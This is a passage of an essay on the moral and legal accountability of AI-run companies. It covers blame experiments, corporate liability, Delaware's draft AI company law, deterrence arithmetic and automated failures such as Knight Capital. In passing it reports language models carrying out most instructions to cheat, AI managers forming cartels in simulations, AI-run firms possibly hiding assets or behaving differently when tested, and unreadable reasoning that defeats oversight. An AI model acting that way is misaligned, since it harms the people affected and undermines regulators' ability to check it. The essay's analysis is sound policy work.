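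Another version reversed the roles, so that an AI asked for money and a human chose to hack. Participants gave the human a score of 94, 20 points more than the AI had received for the same decision. A further version added the company that developed the AI, which had skipped its safety tests. Participants blamed the user less when this company was included, but judged the AI much the same. The experiments used one kind of crime, and each version had between about 50 and 85 participants, all from Britain and the United States.

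The fall from 87 to 50 is mostly fair, because asking for money is much less bad than ordering a theft. But an owner who suspects his system will break the law could get the same leniency if nobody finds out what he suspected.

People can also receive more blame when a machine is involved. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports that after a moral mistake, people held a human more responsible if the teammate was an AI system rather than another human. In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), participants blamed an AI system's developer and user more when the system gave a discriminatory reason for its decision, but not the system itself. These findings apply to settings such as a clinic where a person works alongside the software, but an AI-run firm may have no such person to blame.

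In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two accidents each, such as one in which an AI system deletes a business's data. The jurors divided the fault by percentage among the victim, the company that deployed the system, the person who used it, and the system itself. About 36% of them gave some fault to the system in at least one case. The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

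One juror first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. The second time, the juror assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company, 45% to the user and nothing to the AI. The company's share fell even though it had deployed the system, and the victim's more than doubled. In 73% of the cases where the AI had received some fault, the victim or the user took on part of it. That figure overstates how oddly the jurors behaved, because it includes those who divided the AI's share among the other parties in proportion to their existing fault. In 27% of the cases, the victim or the user ended up with more than a proportional share.

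At the clinics, the company both deploys the system and uses it, so the patients are the only other people who could take the blame. A juror might ask why they never complained about the missing nurses, which would be a cruel question for people who had no other clinic to go to. But Nguyen and colleagues didn't include a version in which an employee made the same mistakes, so we can't tell from their results whether jurors would be kinder to the patients of the human-run company.

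### Setting a goal and leaving the means to a machine

Owners also respond to the prospect of being blamed, including by themselves. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked 597 Americans to report ten rolls of a die, for one cent per point. Someone who rolled a two could earn six cents instead of two by reporting a six. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and the others had to use one of three methods to instruct a machine to report them.

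| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Entered each number | About 95% |
| A machine following rules | Chose what it should report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A machine learning from examples | Chose an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest set of examples | About 50% |
| A machine pursuing a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

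A second experiment let 801 people choose whether to delegate, and those who did behaved in almost exactly the same way. Köbis and colleagues explain this by saying that most people dislike seeing themselves as dishonest and find it easier to cheat if they never have to say what the cheating consists of.

The 15% figure needs careful interpretation because only the most accurate of the dial's seven settings counted as honest. Someone who moved the dial one notch towards profit counted as a partial cheat. The main results still held when the researchers measured the amount of misreporting instead. Nobody could gain more than 60 cents, and the cheating had no obvious victim, so people who cheated in this experiment might not do so if it could cause patients to bleed.

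Still, the dial is a good model of what the owner of an AI-run clinic does. He only has to ask for more profit, and never has to write "leave the evening session without a nurse", an order he might refuse to sign. If the results carry over, some owners will use an AI system to get results they would be ashamed to order, and the bank-hacking experiments suggest that other people will also blame them less for it.

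An owner can do the same with a human manager by setting a savings target and not asking how the manager meets it. The experiments with the dial had no human delegates, so they show that vague instructions make cheating easier, but not that machines do. When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a machine, they did not ask the machine to cheat more. In a similar experiment on declaring income for tax, participants wanted machines to declare 83% and humans 85%.

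The delegates differed much more. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money, while the language models carried out about 60% to 95%. Those models date from 2023 and 2024, and they cheated less when the instructions ended with an explicit ban on misreporting. Even so, an owner who replaces human managers with AI might lose the chance that a manager will refuse to do wrong, although the managers of the human-run clinics in the example did not refuse.

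### Wanting to punish a machine

In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Lima, Cha and colleagues (2020) asked 3,315 Americans about harm caused by a human, an AI program or a robot in medicine or war. On a scale from 0 to 3, the punishment participants wanted averaged 1.4 for the machines and 2.4 for the human. Yet they thought the machines were barely aware of what they had done (0.5, against 1.9 for the human). On average, they also doubted that punishing a machine would deter it or give it what it deserved. They tended to oppose letting machines have physical independence or own assets, even though a machine would need assets to pay compensation as a punishment.

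Lima and colleagues call this a contradiction and see it as support for Danaher's worry about a retribution gap. The contradiction may be smaller than it seems, because the results are averages and many participants wanted no punishment for the machine at all. It is also unclear what people mean by punishing a machine. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (2025) describes an earlier study that asked whether an engineer should be "punished" and a self-driving car "destroyed", as though these were equivalent. Someone can want a dangerous car scrapped without believing that it deserves to suffer.

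People may want to punish machines because they want somebody to pay for the harm. This may be a better explanation than a desire to reform the machines. Participants did think that a machine could learn from its mistakes, but those who thought so were no keener on punishment than anyone else. *Responsible AI and Its Stakeholders* (Lima and Cha, 2020) points out that liability, unlike blame, doesn't require a moral agent. If people do want compensation, it would be reasonable for them to want an AI system held liable, but they would be mistaken to seek the money from a machine that has none.

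### What people's reactions are evidence of

If people would be less outraged by the injuries at the AI-run clinics, a defender of the distinctiveness view could argue that this reveals a moral difference. Philosophers often appeal to intuitions about matched pairs of cases, as Rachels did with the two men and the drowning child, and the intuitions of thousands of people seem at least as good as those of one philosopher. The reactions also aren't arbitrary, because they depend on whether people see prejudice or knowledge behind the act, as Strawson's account of resentment suggests they should.

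I think this argument gets something right, but it only concerns blame.

Participants judged conduct, not how badly off the victims were. In the pollution experiment, they thought the conduct equally wrong whoever managed the fields. Someone who holds the equivalence view can therefore accept all of these results.

The reactions could also be mistaken. A child trapped in a well gets far more attention than thousands of children dying of malaria, but few of us conclude that the child in the well matters more. It is similarly hard to think of a moral reason to blame a robot less because the weather was dry and its fertiliser made people ill. In *When is algorithmic discrimination wrong?*, Reinhardt draws on Deborah Hellman's view that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, whether or not they see it that way. If that is right, a lack of outrage doesn't show that an algorithm's decision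 was morally acceptable.

Stuart and Kneer reply to doubts of this kind that blame is a social phenomenon, and that public opinion often decides who is blameworthy. But the public can blame an innocent person, who is still innocent even though the blame has real consequences for them.

Better information might correct such mistakes, though it isn't obvious whether it would increase or reduce blame. When Bigman and colleagues surveyed 155 workers at Norwegian technology companies, those who said they knew more about AI were less outraged by an algorithm that discriminated against women. They may have understood that the algorithm had no ill will toward women, or people who work with such systems may be inclined to judge them leniently.

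Even if people are right to be less angry, their calm could be dangerous. Public anger leads to boycotts, resignations and inspections, so a company that expects it has a reason to hire enough nurses. Bigman and colleagues warn that discrimination by algorithms may go "unnoticed and unopposed". This worry applies even if no one deserves the anger, since the patients still need the nurses back.

The evidence for the danger is weaker than the evidence for the difference in outrage. The Norwegian workers were less outraged by the algorithm, but the survey found no significant difference in how much they wanted the company to apologise, investigate itself and hire more women. Most of the other participants were paid a dollar or less to read short stories about invented companies, and they might behave quite differently if a clinic injured one of their relatives.

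These readings are compatible, because people can be angry with more than one thing. It may be right to resent the AI system less than a human manager if the system has no contempt for anyone. But it would be a mistake to be as lenient with an owner who ignored an obvious risk, and dangerous if that left him with nothing to fear. The experiment with the sexist programmers suggests a partial remedy, since participants were as outraged by the algorithm as by a human once they knew that sexist people had made it. The equivalent at the clinics would be to publish the owner's instructions to the system.

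## Who can be sued, fined or imprisoned

Legal liability often does not match moral blame. A court can make a blameless company pay for an injury, and a callous owner may have broken no law. The patients at the clinics need money for their treatment, and the next company needs a legal incentive to employ enough nurses. The law may be less effective at providing either when an AI system runs the company.

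### How the law reaches a company

A company acts only through people or machines, so the law needs rules about whose conduct counts as the company's. The most important rule for injured people is vicarious liability, which makes an employer pay for the wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work. If a nurse at the human-run clinics carelessly leaves a needle loose, the patient can sue the nurse, the company or both, and will usually sue the company because it has more money. The company must pay even if it chose and trained the nurse well.

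This rule doesn't cover everything an employee does. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a Wal-Mart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. They think Wal-Mart should pay if a manager ordered the killings, gave the employee an incentive to commit them, or could easily have prevented them by choosing or supervising staff better. But most murderers have private reasons that their employers know nothing about, and in those cases the law has to deal with the murderer directly.

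Regulators can often fine a company without proving that anyone meant to break the law. For example, it may be enough to show that a ward had two nurses when it needed four. More serious crimes require intent or some other guilty state of mind, and courts have to find it in the people who work for the company. American federal law makes this fairly easy. Since 1909, when the Supreme Court ruled against a railway that had paid illegal rebates, one employee's crime has been enough to make a company guilty if the employee committed it on the job and at least partly for the company's benefit.

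English law traditionally allowed a company to be convicted of manslaughter only if someone senior enough to count as its "directing mind" was guilty. The prosecution of the ferry company over the 1987 sinking of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* collapsed in 1990 because the judge found too little evidence that any one senior person was guilty. A 2007 Act lets British prosecutors rely on how the senior managers as a group ran the company.

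Directors owe their duties to the company, so its shareholders can sometimes sue them on its behalf, but people the company injures usually can't. In 2015, three people died after eating ice cream contaminated with listeria, made by the Texan company Blue Bell. Delaware's Supreme Court later allowed a shareholder to sue the directors, who had apparently made no effort to set up a system for monitoring food safety. Any damages would have gone to Blue Bell rather than to the victims' families.

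Managers can also commit crimes themselves. In 1975 the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain, who had been fined $250 over a rat infestation in one of the chain's warehouses. Park hadn't caused the infestation, but he had the authority to end it and had failed to do so.

Finally, a court can set aside limited liability if the owners have abused it, for example by mixing the company's money with their own, but judges are reluctant to do this. In a New York case from 1966, the owner of a taxi business had divided it into ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. One of the cabs had badly injured a pedestrian. The court said that the companies having so little money was not enough reason to make the owner pay, and that the legislature should raise the required insurance if it was too low.

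### When no person made the decision

Most of these rules also work against the AI-run clinics if the company has assets and the courts can reach its owner. Patients can sue the company, regulators can fine it, and a court can pursue an owner who empties its bank account.

Under AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026, someone who developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer defend a claim by arguing that the system caused the harm on its own (Markovic, 2026, *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law*). Defendants can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or that something else caused it. So a clinic company in California can't avoid liability just by blaming its AI manager, but it isn't automatically liable for everything the manager does. The law also doesn't ensure that the company has enough money to pay damages.

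Vicarious liability is less straightforward. The law treats an AI system as a thing, like a car or a dog, and not as an employee. A court might therefore treat it as equipment and ask whether the company took reasonable care in choosing, instructing and supervising it. On that test, the patients should win against an owner who asked for profit and set no minimum number of nurses, but they might lose against the careful owner whose system registered porters as nurses. If a human manager had done the same thing to save the company money, the company would have had to pay however careful its owner was. A legislature could easily close this gap by treating whatever an AI manager does in running the business as the company's own act.

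The company is harder to convict of a serious crime. Suppose the AI system correctly predicted the infections and cut nursing staff anyway. If a human manager had done this, prosecutors might charge the company with manslaughter. But nobody at the AI-run company made that decision, so prosecutors have no guilty mind to attribute to the company. The British Act has a similar weakness, because it defines senior management as the persons who play a significant part in the important decisions, and an AI system isn't legally a person. A company with an AI manager and a passive owner might have no senior management under that definition.

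The AI-run company also has no manager to imprison. Blycha and colleagues point out that AI systems lack the humanlike bodies and feelings that make punishment effective. Neither company can itself be imprisoned, but the human-run company has a manager who controls the rota and is presumably afraid of prison.

### Companies that a program controls

Legal scholars anticipated this before any AI system could run a shop. In the mid-2010s, Shawn Bayern described how someone might put software in charge of a limited liability company (LLC), a flexible kind of business whose owners, called members, can write most of its rules themselves. A founder could use this method to create the kind of entity that LoPucki described, by handing the company over to a program and withdrawing. Many states dissolve an LLC that has had no members for a few months. Bayern thought that careful drafting of the company's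 rules could avoid this, though other scholars doubt that the courts would allow it.

LoPucki argued for banning companies run by algorithms because they would be useful mainly for crime. In *Human Indignity*, Yampolskiy (2018) also thought existing company law could give AI systems legal personhood, and warned that artificial entities might exploit flaws in the legal system.

Arbel and colleagues conclude the opposite, that a new kind of company is the best way to control AI systems. They begin with a story set in 2030. You let an AI assistant improve your slow internet connection, and it makes 17 copies of itself, which consult other companies' systems. Three months later, two FBI agents come to your door because your network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the AI systems involved no longer exist, and the rest deny responsibility.

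Arbel and colleagues use "thin" identification to mean connecting each thing an AI system does to a human, so that an investigator can find out who is answerable for it, much as banks have to know who their customers are. "Thick" identification means sorting the AI systems themselves into lasting units, each with a coherent set of goals, so that a penalty falls on the unit that misbehaved. They think the law needs both, because the people who use AI agents often can't predict what the agents will do, and watching every step would cost more than the agents save. In such cases, they argue, the law should give the agent itself a reason to behave, just as it gives a Wal-Mart employee a reason not to murder anyone.

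The A-corp is meant to provide both kinds of identification. Its human owner gives an AI manager a secure digital certificate, and no act legally counts as the A-corp's without it. The manager can pass on limited permissions to other AI systems. Thin identification is easy because every certificate leads back to a registered owner.

Thick identification is supposed to emerge by itself. An AI system needs money and computing power to pursue any goal, and it would hold these through the A-corp. It therefore has a reason to share control only with systems that have the same goals. A-corps whose controllers have different goals from one another will waste their resources and disappear. The survivors will be stable units that avoid losing money, so the threat of damages will make them careful. This does not require AI systems to be conscious or to care about the law.

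The certificate would work well for contracts and payments, because the other party can insist on seeing it. But an AI system that breaks into a neighbour's network doesn't need anyone's consent, so it would have no reason to show it. The argument about survival is also weaker than it looks, because competition removes A-corps that waste their resources, not necessarily those that break the law. If understaffing a clinic earns more than it costs, competition will favour the A-corps that do it.

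Yuval Noah Harari, quoted in the Irish Times' *Argentina's AI chief executives are a scary thought* (2026), worries that an AI chief executive facing bankruptcy would "presumably be willing to do anything to avoid that fate". This is speculation, but it raises another difficulty, because Arbel and colleagues rely on the same motive. A system that badly wants to keep its money has a reason to hide it as well as a reason to obey the law.

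Hoel and Aguirre (2026) think in *The Rights Monster* that companies run entirely by machines would start a slide towards human disempowerment. At least four American states prohibit AI personhood, but as Markovic notes, an M-corp would escape these bans because it would legally be an ordinary company, even with software in charge. Like LoPucki, Hoel (2026) argues in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"* that the software would in effect acquire the company's rights.

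Hoel and Aguirre argue that the worst punishment an M-corp can face is a fine or dissolution, so it can break a rule whenever the expected profit exceeds the expected fine. A human-run competitor must also consider the chance that somebody goes to prison.

### What a fine can do

We can test this argument by adding more made-up figures to the clinic example, in which the company saves $6 million. Suppose regulators have a 30% chance of catching a company that understaffs its clinics, and the fine is $10 million. The expected fine is $3 million, which is less than the saving, so the company can expect to profit from breaking the law.

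Now suppose a human manager has to sign the rota. She faces a 6% chance of a prison term that she would pay $10 million to avoid, an expected cost of $600,000. Her bonus for saving the money is $300,000, so she refuses. The threat of prison works here because it makes the crime a loss for the person who decides, even though the company would still profit.

Without such a manager, the fine must provide all the deterrence. At a 30% chance of detection, it must be $20 million for the expected fine to equal the $6 million gain. But if the company has only $12 million in assets, it can't lose more than that, whatever the fine. Its expected loss is then $3.6 million, so understaffing is still profitable. Economists call such a company judgment-proof.

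However, the AI-run company may be easier to catch. If full records of what its system did raise the chance of detection to 60%, and the fine takes everything the company has, its expected loss is $7.2 million, so it would do better to hire the nurses.

| Chance of detection | What the company loses if caught | Expected loss | Result of saving $6 million on nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $10 million | $3 million | Gains $3 million on average |
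| 30% | $20 million | $6 million | Breaks even |
| 30% | $12 million (all its assets) | $3.6 million | Gains $2.4 million on average |
| 60% | $12 million (all its assets) | $7.2 million | Loses $1.2 million on average |

So Hoel and Aguirre are right that removing the manager can remove a deterrent, but better records can sometimes replace it. Which effect is larger depends on the numbers, and the 6% may be the least realistic of them.

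If regulators catch only 30% of offenders, the manager faces a 6% chance of prison only if one in five of those caught is imprisoned. If one in ten were imprisoned, her chance would be 3% and the expected cost of prison would equal her bonus. She would sign if prison were any less likely than that.

American executives occasionally go to prison for harming people. Stewart Parnell, who ran the Peanut Corporation of America, received 28 years in 2015 for knowingly shipping food contaminated with salmonella, in an outbreak linked to nine deaths. Don Blankenship, the head of the coal company Massey Energy, served a year for conspiring to break mine safety rules, after an explosion at one of its mines killed 29 workers. But people remember these cases partly because they are unusual. The law professor Brandon Garrett studied about 300 settlements between federal prosecutors and companies from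 2001 to 2014. In about two-thirds of them, prosecutors charged no individual, and many of the people they did convict avoided prison. Nobody went to prison for the *Deepwater Horizon* disaster. The managers who cut the nurses at the human-run clinics may have known that they were unlikely to go to prison for it.

The company could also pay the manager more. It expects to gain $3 million after the fine, so it can afford to raise her bonus from $300,000 to $700,000, and then she would sign. But an unusually large bonus would look bad in court, and she might work out from it exactly what she was agreeing to.

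However, if regulators catch the company, a manager may lose her job, her professional licence and her friends' good opinion, even if nobody goes to prison. A 30% chance of losing a career worth $2 million adds another $600,000 to her expected loss. Managers also don't always weigh expected losses against profits. Some would never knowingly endanger patients, and others would be too frightened of prison to take even a tiny risk of it. An AI manager has no career or friends to lose, though its developer may have trained it to obey the law whatever the profit, so that the size of the fine wouldn't matter. The cartels in Andon Labs' simulations suggest that owners shouldn't count on an AI manager to obey the law.

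Human managers seem to provide some extra deterrence, but much less than Hoel and Aguirre's comparison suggests if we take it to mean that crooked executives usually go to prison.

### Moving the money and reading the records

The last row of the table assumes that the company still has its $12 million when regulators catch it. If it has paid $4 million to its owner by then, it can lose only $8 million. Its expected loss falls to $4.8 million, and understaffing is profitable again even with a 60% chance of detection. At that chance of detection, regulators must be able to collect at least $10 million to remove the profit from understaffing.

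Hoel and Aguirre think M-corps would be especially good at keeping assets out of reach. According to Markovic, they imagine a large group of related M-corps that register in a permissive country and do business elsewhere. When regulators pursue one, it moves what assets it can to the others, and the group goes to court to slow the process down. Dissolving the company might achieve little, since a copy of its software could carry on in another one.

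People can do most of this too. The New York taxi owner had ten companies in 1966. But he presumably had to pay lawyers and keep ten sets of accounts, whereas an AI system could do this work for thousands of companies very cheaply. Claudio Zucca thinks this is what distinguishes AI entities from ordinary firms, according to the abstract of his paper in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). When owners can split a business into many companies at almost no cost, a capital requirement for each company loses its effect. A rule that applied to the whole group would be harder to avoid.

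Some legal scholars would go further and make shareholders personally liable for injuries their company causes. Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed this in 1991 for companies in general, mainly because accident victims, unlike banks and suppliers, never agreed to deal with a company that might be unable to pay them. Dialysis patients with only one clinic within reach are in much the same position. If the owner of the AI-run clinics were personally liable, the $12 million limit would disappear, and a $20 million fine could have its full effect. This remedy would help the patients of both companies, so it would be odd to demand it only for companies that an AI runs.

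The higher chance of detection also depends on somebody being able to use the records. Markovic reports Hoel and Aguirre's objection that an M-corp's reasoning might fill millions or even billions of documents, and that some developers are training models to reason in forms that people find harder to read. This is a serious problem if prosecutors have to prove intent, as they do for fraud. It matters much less for the missing nurses, because an inspector can compare the rota with the legal minimum and count the people on the ward without reading the system's reasoning.

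### Delaware's draft

A Delaware proposal would test several of these remedies. Nearly 2.3 million businesses have registered in the state, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026). *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026), a draft bill, would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), with an AI agent as its legal manager. The state would admit a few AICs to supervised tests of up to 24 months each.

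On 19 November 2026, Quinn reported that nobody had yet introduced the bill in the legislature. James Comer, chair of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor on 26 October asking for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed a similar kind of company in June.

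Critics of the draft have focused on how it protects owners. An AIC would have a single owner, whom the bill calls its member and who would normally not have to pay the AIC's debts. The bill's principal drafter told Spotlight Delaware that people form limited liability companies so that the owners are "not automatically liable" for what the company owes. That is true, and the draft's protection has more conditions than an ordinary company's.

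- The AIC must be "adequately capitalized". Among other things, it must hold cash, or something close to cash, at least equal to a minimum that Delaware's Secretary of State sets, and its assets must exceed its debts by at least the same amount.
- It can't pay profits to its owner if that would leave it with less than this.
- The owner is liable if he used the AIC for fraud or for a wilful violation of the law, or let it do business that he knew or should have known was outside its stated purpose.
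- The owner also remains liable for his own conduct under other laws.

The draft defines a wilful violation to include conduct that a person should have known was of a prohibited kind. This might cover the owner who suspects that his clinics are short of nurses and avoids finding out. He should certainly have known that understaffing is illegal. But he could argue that someone who never logs in hasn't "used" the company to do anything, and a court would have to decide whether he was right.

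The rules on capital are also unclear. The owner must keep adding money as needed to keep the AIC adequately capitalised, and the AIC's creditors can enforce this duty. If patients won $20 million from an AIC with $1 million in assets, the owner would apparently have to make up the difference. That would help the patients but defeat the purpose of limited liability, so a court might well interpret the duty more narrowly.

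Deterrence therefore depends on the minimum. If the Secretary of State set it at $15 million for a company that runs clinics, a 60% chance of detection would be more than enough to make understaffing unprofitable. If it were $1 million, the AIC could pay the savings to its owner long before an inspector noticed the shortage of nurses.

The draft makes intent easier to prove against AI managers than the law usually does against human ones. It presumes that an AI agent knows whatever it could work out from its training and data, and that it intended its actions and any consequences a sensible person would have foreseen. The company would have to show that the system did not intend an infection, a burden most human-run companies would consider very unfair. A prosecutor wouldn't have to search a billion documents for the moment when the system decided to risk one.

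The AI agent must also document every action in a signed record, which the state, but not the public, can inspect on request. Under the draft, the records that companies submit to the trial's administrators would be exempt from public disclosure, although Patrick Callahan, a member of Delaware's AI commission, promised that the trial would have "regulators, and the public, involved from the start", according to Government Technology. Patients who want to know whether an AI manager has cut corners elsewhere would have to rely on the state to tell them, or go to court.

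In any case, dialysis patients couldn't be an AIC's customers during the trial, because a company may test its AI agent only with a "counterparty", which the draft defines to exclude individual human beings. This is a sensible precaution, but it means we would learn little from the trial about how well the law protects people who can't choose another supplier. An AIC could still hurt people indirectly without their agreement, for instance by drawing up rotas for a company that owns clinics.

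### Whether machines are easier to hold accountable

Supporters of AI-run companies claim that the law can cope with them, and some think it would cope better than it does with people. In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue that a legal identity gives victims "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach" and makes an AI agent's actions traceable. Nay runs an AI company and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, so both have reasons to want the plan to succeed.

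Their argument is strongest when the alternative is an AI agent that belongs to nobody, like some of those in the story about the internet connection. A registered company with $12 million is clearly a better target than a program that has vanished. But an AI-run company may be no better a target than a human-run one, which already has a name, an address and a bank account.

But AI managers are easier to test than human managers. Investigators can give a copy of the system the same forecast and budget, and see whether it cuts the nurses again. They can then add a minimum staffing rule and see whether that stops it. This wouldn't work with a human manager, who would remember the first decision and could follow a lawyer's advice on how to respond. The test is useful only if the system behaves as it does at work, which it might not if it can tell it is being tested.

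An AI system may also be easier to correct. If regulators dismiss a manager who cut nurses, her successor will have the same savings target, but if they make the company change its AI system, the change can reach every clinic on the same day. If nothing else works, they can switch the system off. Delaware would require applicants to show that they can shut their system down, and its officials could suspend an AIC without waiting for a trial if they had reasonable grounds for believing that it was harming residents, though we wouldn't want them to be able to imprison people so easily.

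Dissolving a company raises no such worry, because companies have only the rights that the state gives them. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) contrasts them with human beings, whose basic rights don't depend on the state. But dissolving a company can hurt many innocent people. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after its conviction in 2002, about 28,000 people in the United States lost their jobs, and the Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later. Prosecutors have been wary of destroying large companies ever since. An AI-run company might have fewer employees, but the dialysis patients would still need someone to run the clinics. Replacing the AI system and keeping the company open would usually be better, if a new manager is ready.

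Insurance could help in a similar way. If the law required the clinics to carry enough insurance, patients would be compensated even if the company had no money, and an insurer that expected to pay would want to see the staffing figures. Insurers manage well when accidents happen independently, as most car crashes do. Zucca points out in the abstract that many AI entities may run on the same model, so one defect could harm people at all of them at once. An insurer that covered all those clinics might then be unable to pay. Zucca thinks that the developer's incentives would matter most in that situation, and that under current rules the developer pays for only a small part of the harm.

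According to Markovic, Hoel and Aguirre want every company to have at least one identifiable human who actually controls it and is responsible for what it does. They also want a national registry that links each AI agent to a human supervisor, a ban on reasoning that people can't read, and more liability for developers who build opaque systems. These proposals overlap with the A-corp more than the tone of the debate suggests, since an A-corp must also have identifiable human owners. The main disagreement is over whether it is enough that the law can find the owner, or whether a person must also control the company.

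The clinic calculation supports Hoel and Aguirre on this point. The manager's fear of prison prevented the understaffing only because she could refuse to sign the rota. An owner who is merely easy to find may lose his investment, but the table already includes that loss, and it wasn't always enough to prevent the understaffing.

They admit they don't know how to stop people from taking money to act as the accountable human. Someone might accept $100,000 a year to have his name on the register and never look at a rota. Threatening him with prison can't bring back any nurses if he has no power over the clinics. But if he has that power and expects prosecutors to ask how he used it, he will probably want to see the staffing figures every month.

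## Whether scale and speed make a moral difference

Scale and speed can be reasons against allowing AI-run firms, because these firms might harm many more people than human-run firms do, and much faster. But scale and speed can't make one harm worse than an identical one. If both clinic companies injure the same 40 patients over the same months, the two harms are equal in scale and speed.

Scale and speed may be very good reasons to treat harms by AI-run firms differently, but a government deciding whether to license AI-run clinics would need to know whether AI management makes firms larger or faster and, if it does, what could limit the damage.

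### Copies of one manager

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel uses Google to illustrate the limits on human chief executives. Sundar Pichai can't personally oversee the company's 200,000 employees, so he relies on middle managers and filtered reports. Patel imagines replacing Google's 30,000 middle managers with copies of a single AI chief executive. The copies wouldn't need to sleep, and they could plan every product, check every software change and answer every customer. A central system could learn from all of them. Google could also copy a successful team, or a whole business, and set it to work in another industry. A human-run company can't do this because it can't copy the people who make it successful.

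*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey of open questions for economists, relates AI agents to the old puzzle of why one big firm doesn't produce everything. Part of the usual answer is that people communicate slowly and sometimes shirk, so a company becomes harder to coordinate as it grows. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and developers might be able to design them not to shirk. When one agent learns to do a job better, the firm can give the improvement to all the others. The survey describes a model in which falling coordination costs suddenly turn an economy of many specialised firms into one with a few large firms that operate in many industries.

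This is mostly theory. Trials of single AI-run shops can't test it, and Patel is only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work. The essay also gives a reason to expect limits. A firm has to check its internal plans against real profits and losses, and a very large firm may lose touch with them. Patel claims that copied managers would have no interests that conflict with the company's, but adds in a footnote that conflict between managers and shareholders would get worse, because the managers would know everything and the shareholders roughly nothing. That is a large exception, since shareholders are among the people we would expect to notice if the firm was hurting somebody.

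### Fifty thousand refused claims

Suppose that the company that runs the clinics has bought a health insurer with ten offices. Because of a badly written rule, each office wrongly refuses 50 claims a day for ten days, which makes 5,000 wrong refusals. Now suppose that an AI system applies the same bad rule at ten times the pace. The result depends on when somebody reviews its decisions:

| Wrong refusals per office per day | When review comes | Total wrong refusals |
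|---|---|---|
| 50 | Day 10 | 5,000 |
| 500 | Day 10 | 50,000 |
| 500 | At the 5,000th wrong refusal, on day 1 | 5,000 |

The total number of wrong refusals is the daily number multiplied by the number of days before someone corrects the rule. If the firm refuses claims ten times faster, the harm stays the same only if correction comes ten times sooner. Speed therefore matters when correction doesn't speed up to match. A slow firm can do more damage than a fast one if nobody corrects it. For example, ten offices that each refuse 50 valid claims a day will refuse 182,500 in a year.

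The last row of the table is harder to achieve than it looks, because an insurer that could identify wrong refusals as it made them presumably wouldn't make them. In practice, it would have to stop in response to some other warning sign, such as a sudden rise in the share of claims it refused. Waiting for complaints would allow many more wrong refusals. If patients take a month to appeal, however fast the insurer's software is, the slow insurer will have wrongly refused 15,000 claims before the first appeal arrives, and the fast one 150,000.

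The Australian government's Robodebt scheme crudely averaged people's incomes to decide whether they had been overpaid welfare. Officials had been checking about 20,000 suspected overpayments a year, and automation raised this to as many as 20,000 a week. A tribunal member began ruling against the method in 2017, but the government kept using it until late 2019. By then it had unlawfully claimed money from more than 400,000 people. Ministers and civil servants were in charge throughout and had more than two years to respond to the rulings.

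### Two failures on Wall Street

Automated mistakes that happen too fast for people to follow have the longest history in financial markets. On 6 May 2010, a fund manager's algorithm began selling futures contracts that track an index of large American companies. It sold about 35,000 of them between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The fund had set it to sell in proportion to trading volume, whatever the price. There were too few ordinary buyers, so high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, passed contracts back and forth among themselves. This raised the volume, so the algorithm sold more.

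The trouble then spread to individual shares. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that many automated traders hit their own safety limits and stopped trading, which left so few buyers and sellers that some shares sold for less than a penny and others for $100,000. Each firm's decision to stop was sensible, but together these decisions made the crash worse. Hadfield and Koh put the loss at about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, though prices recovered most of it the same day.

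A five-second pause was enough to reverse the fall in futures prices. The exchange's computers imposed it automatically at 2:45:28, and CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, says the pause gave traders time to enter new orders. The fund's algorithm kept selling until 2:51, when prices were already rising. The following month, American regulators approved a similar pause for individual shares, halting trading for five minutes whenever a share's price moved by 10% within five minutes (CNNMoney, 2010).

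Knight Capital, a large American broker, had no such brake. The SEC, which regulates American securities markets, describes the firm's failure in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). A technician forgot to copy new software to one of eight servers, which still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. When the market opened on 1 August 2012, customers' orders set the old program running. Its check for whether an order had been filled no longer worked, so it kept buying and selling. In 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

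Speed was only part of the problem. Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error in the hour and a half before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't stop the trading. The SEC concluded that without proper controls, speed "can turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

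People ran Knight and the fund, so these cases are evidence about automation rather than AI management. A human-run firm can use very fast software, and an AI-run firm may be in a business that doesn't need it. An AI manager might also have read the 97 emails. The cases would apply more directly to AI-run firms if AI managers brought the same speed to decisions that now take several meetings, such as whether to change an insurer's rules for refusing claims. Those meetings give people time to object.

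### The same mistake in ten offices

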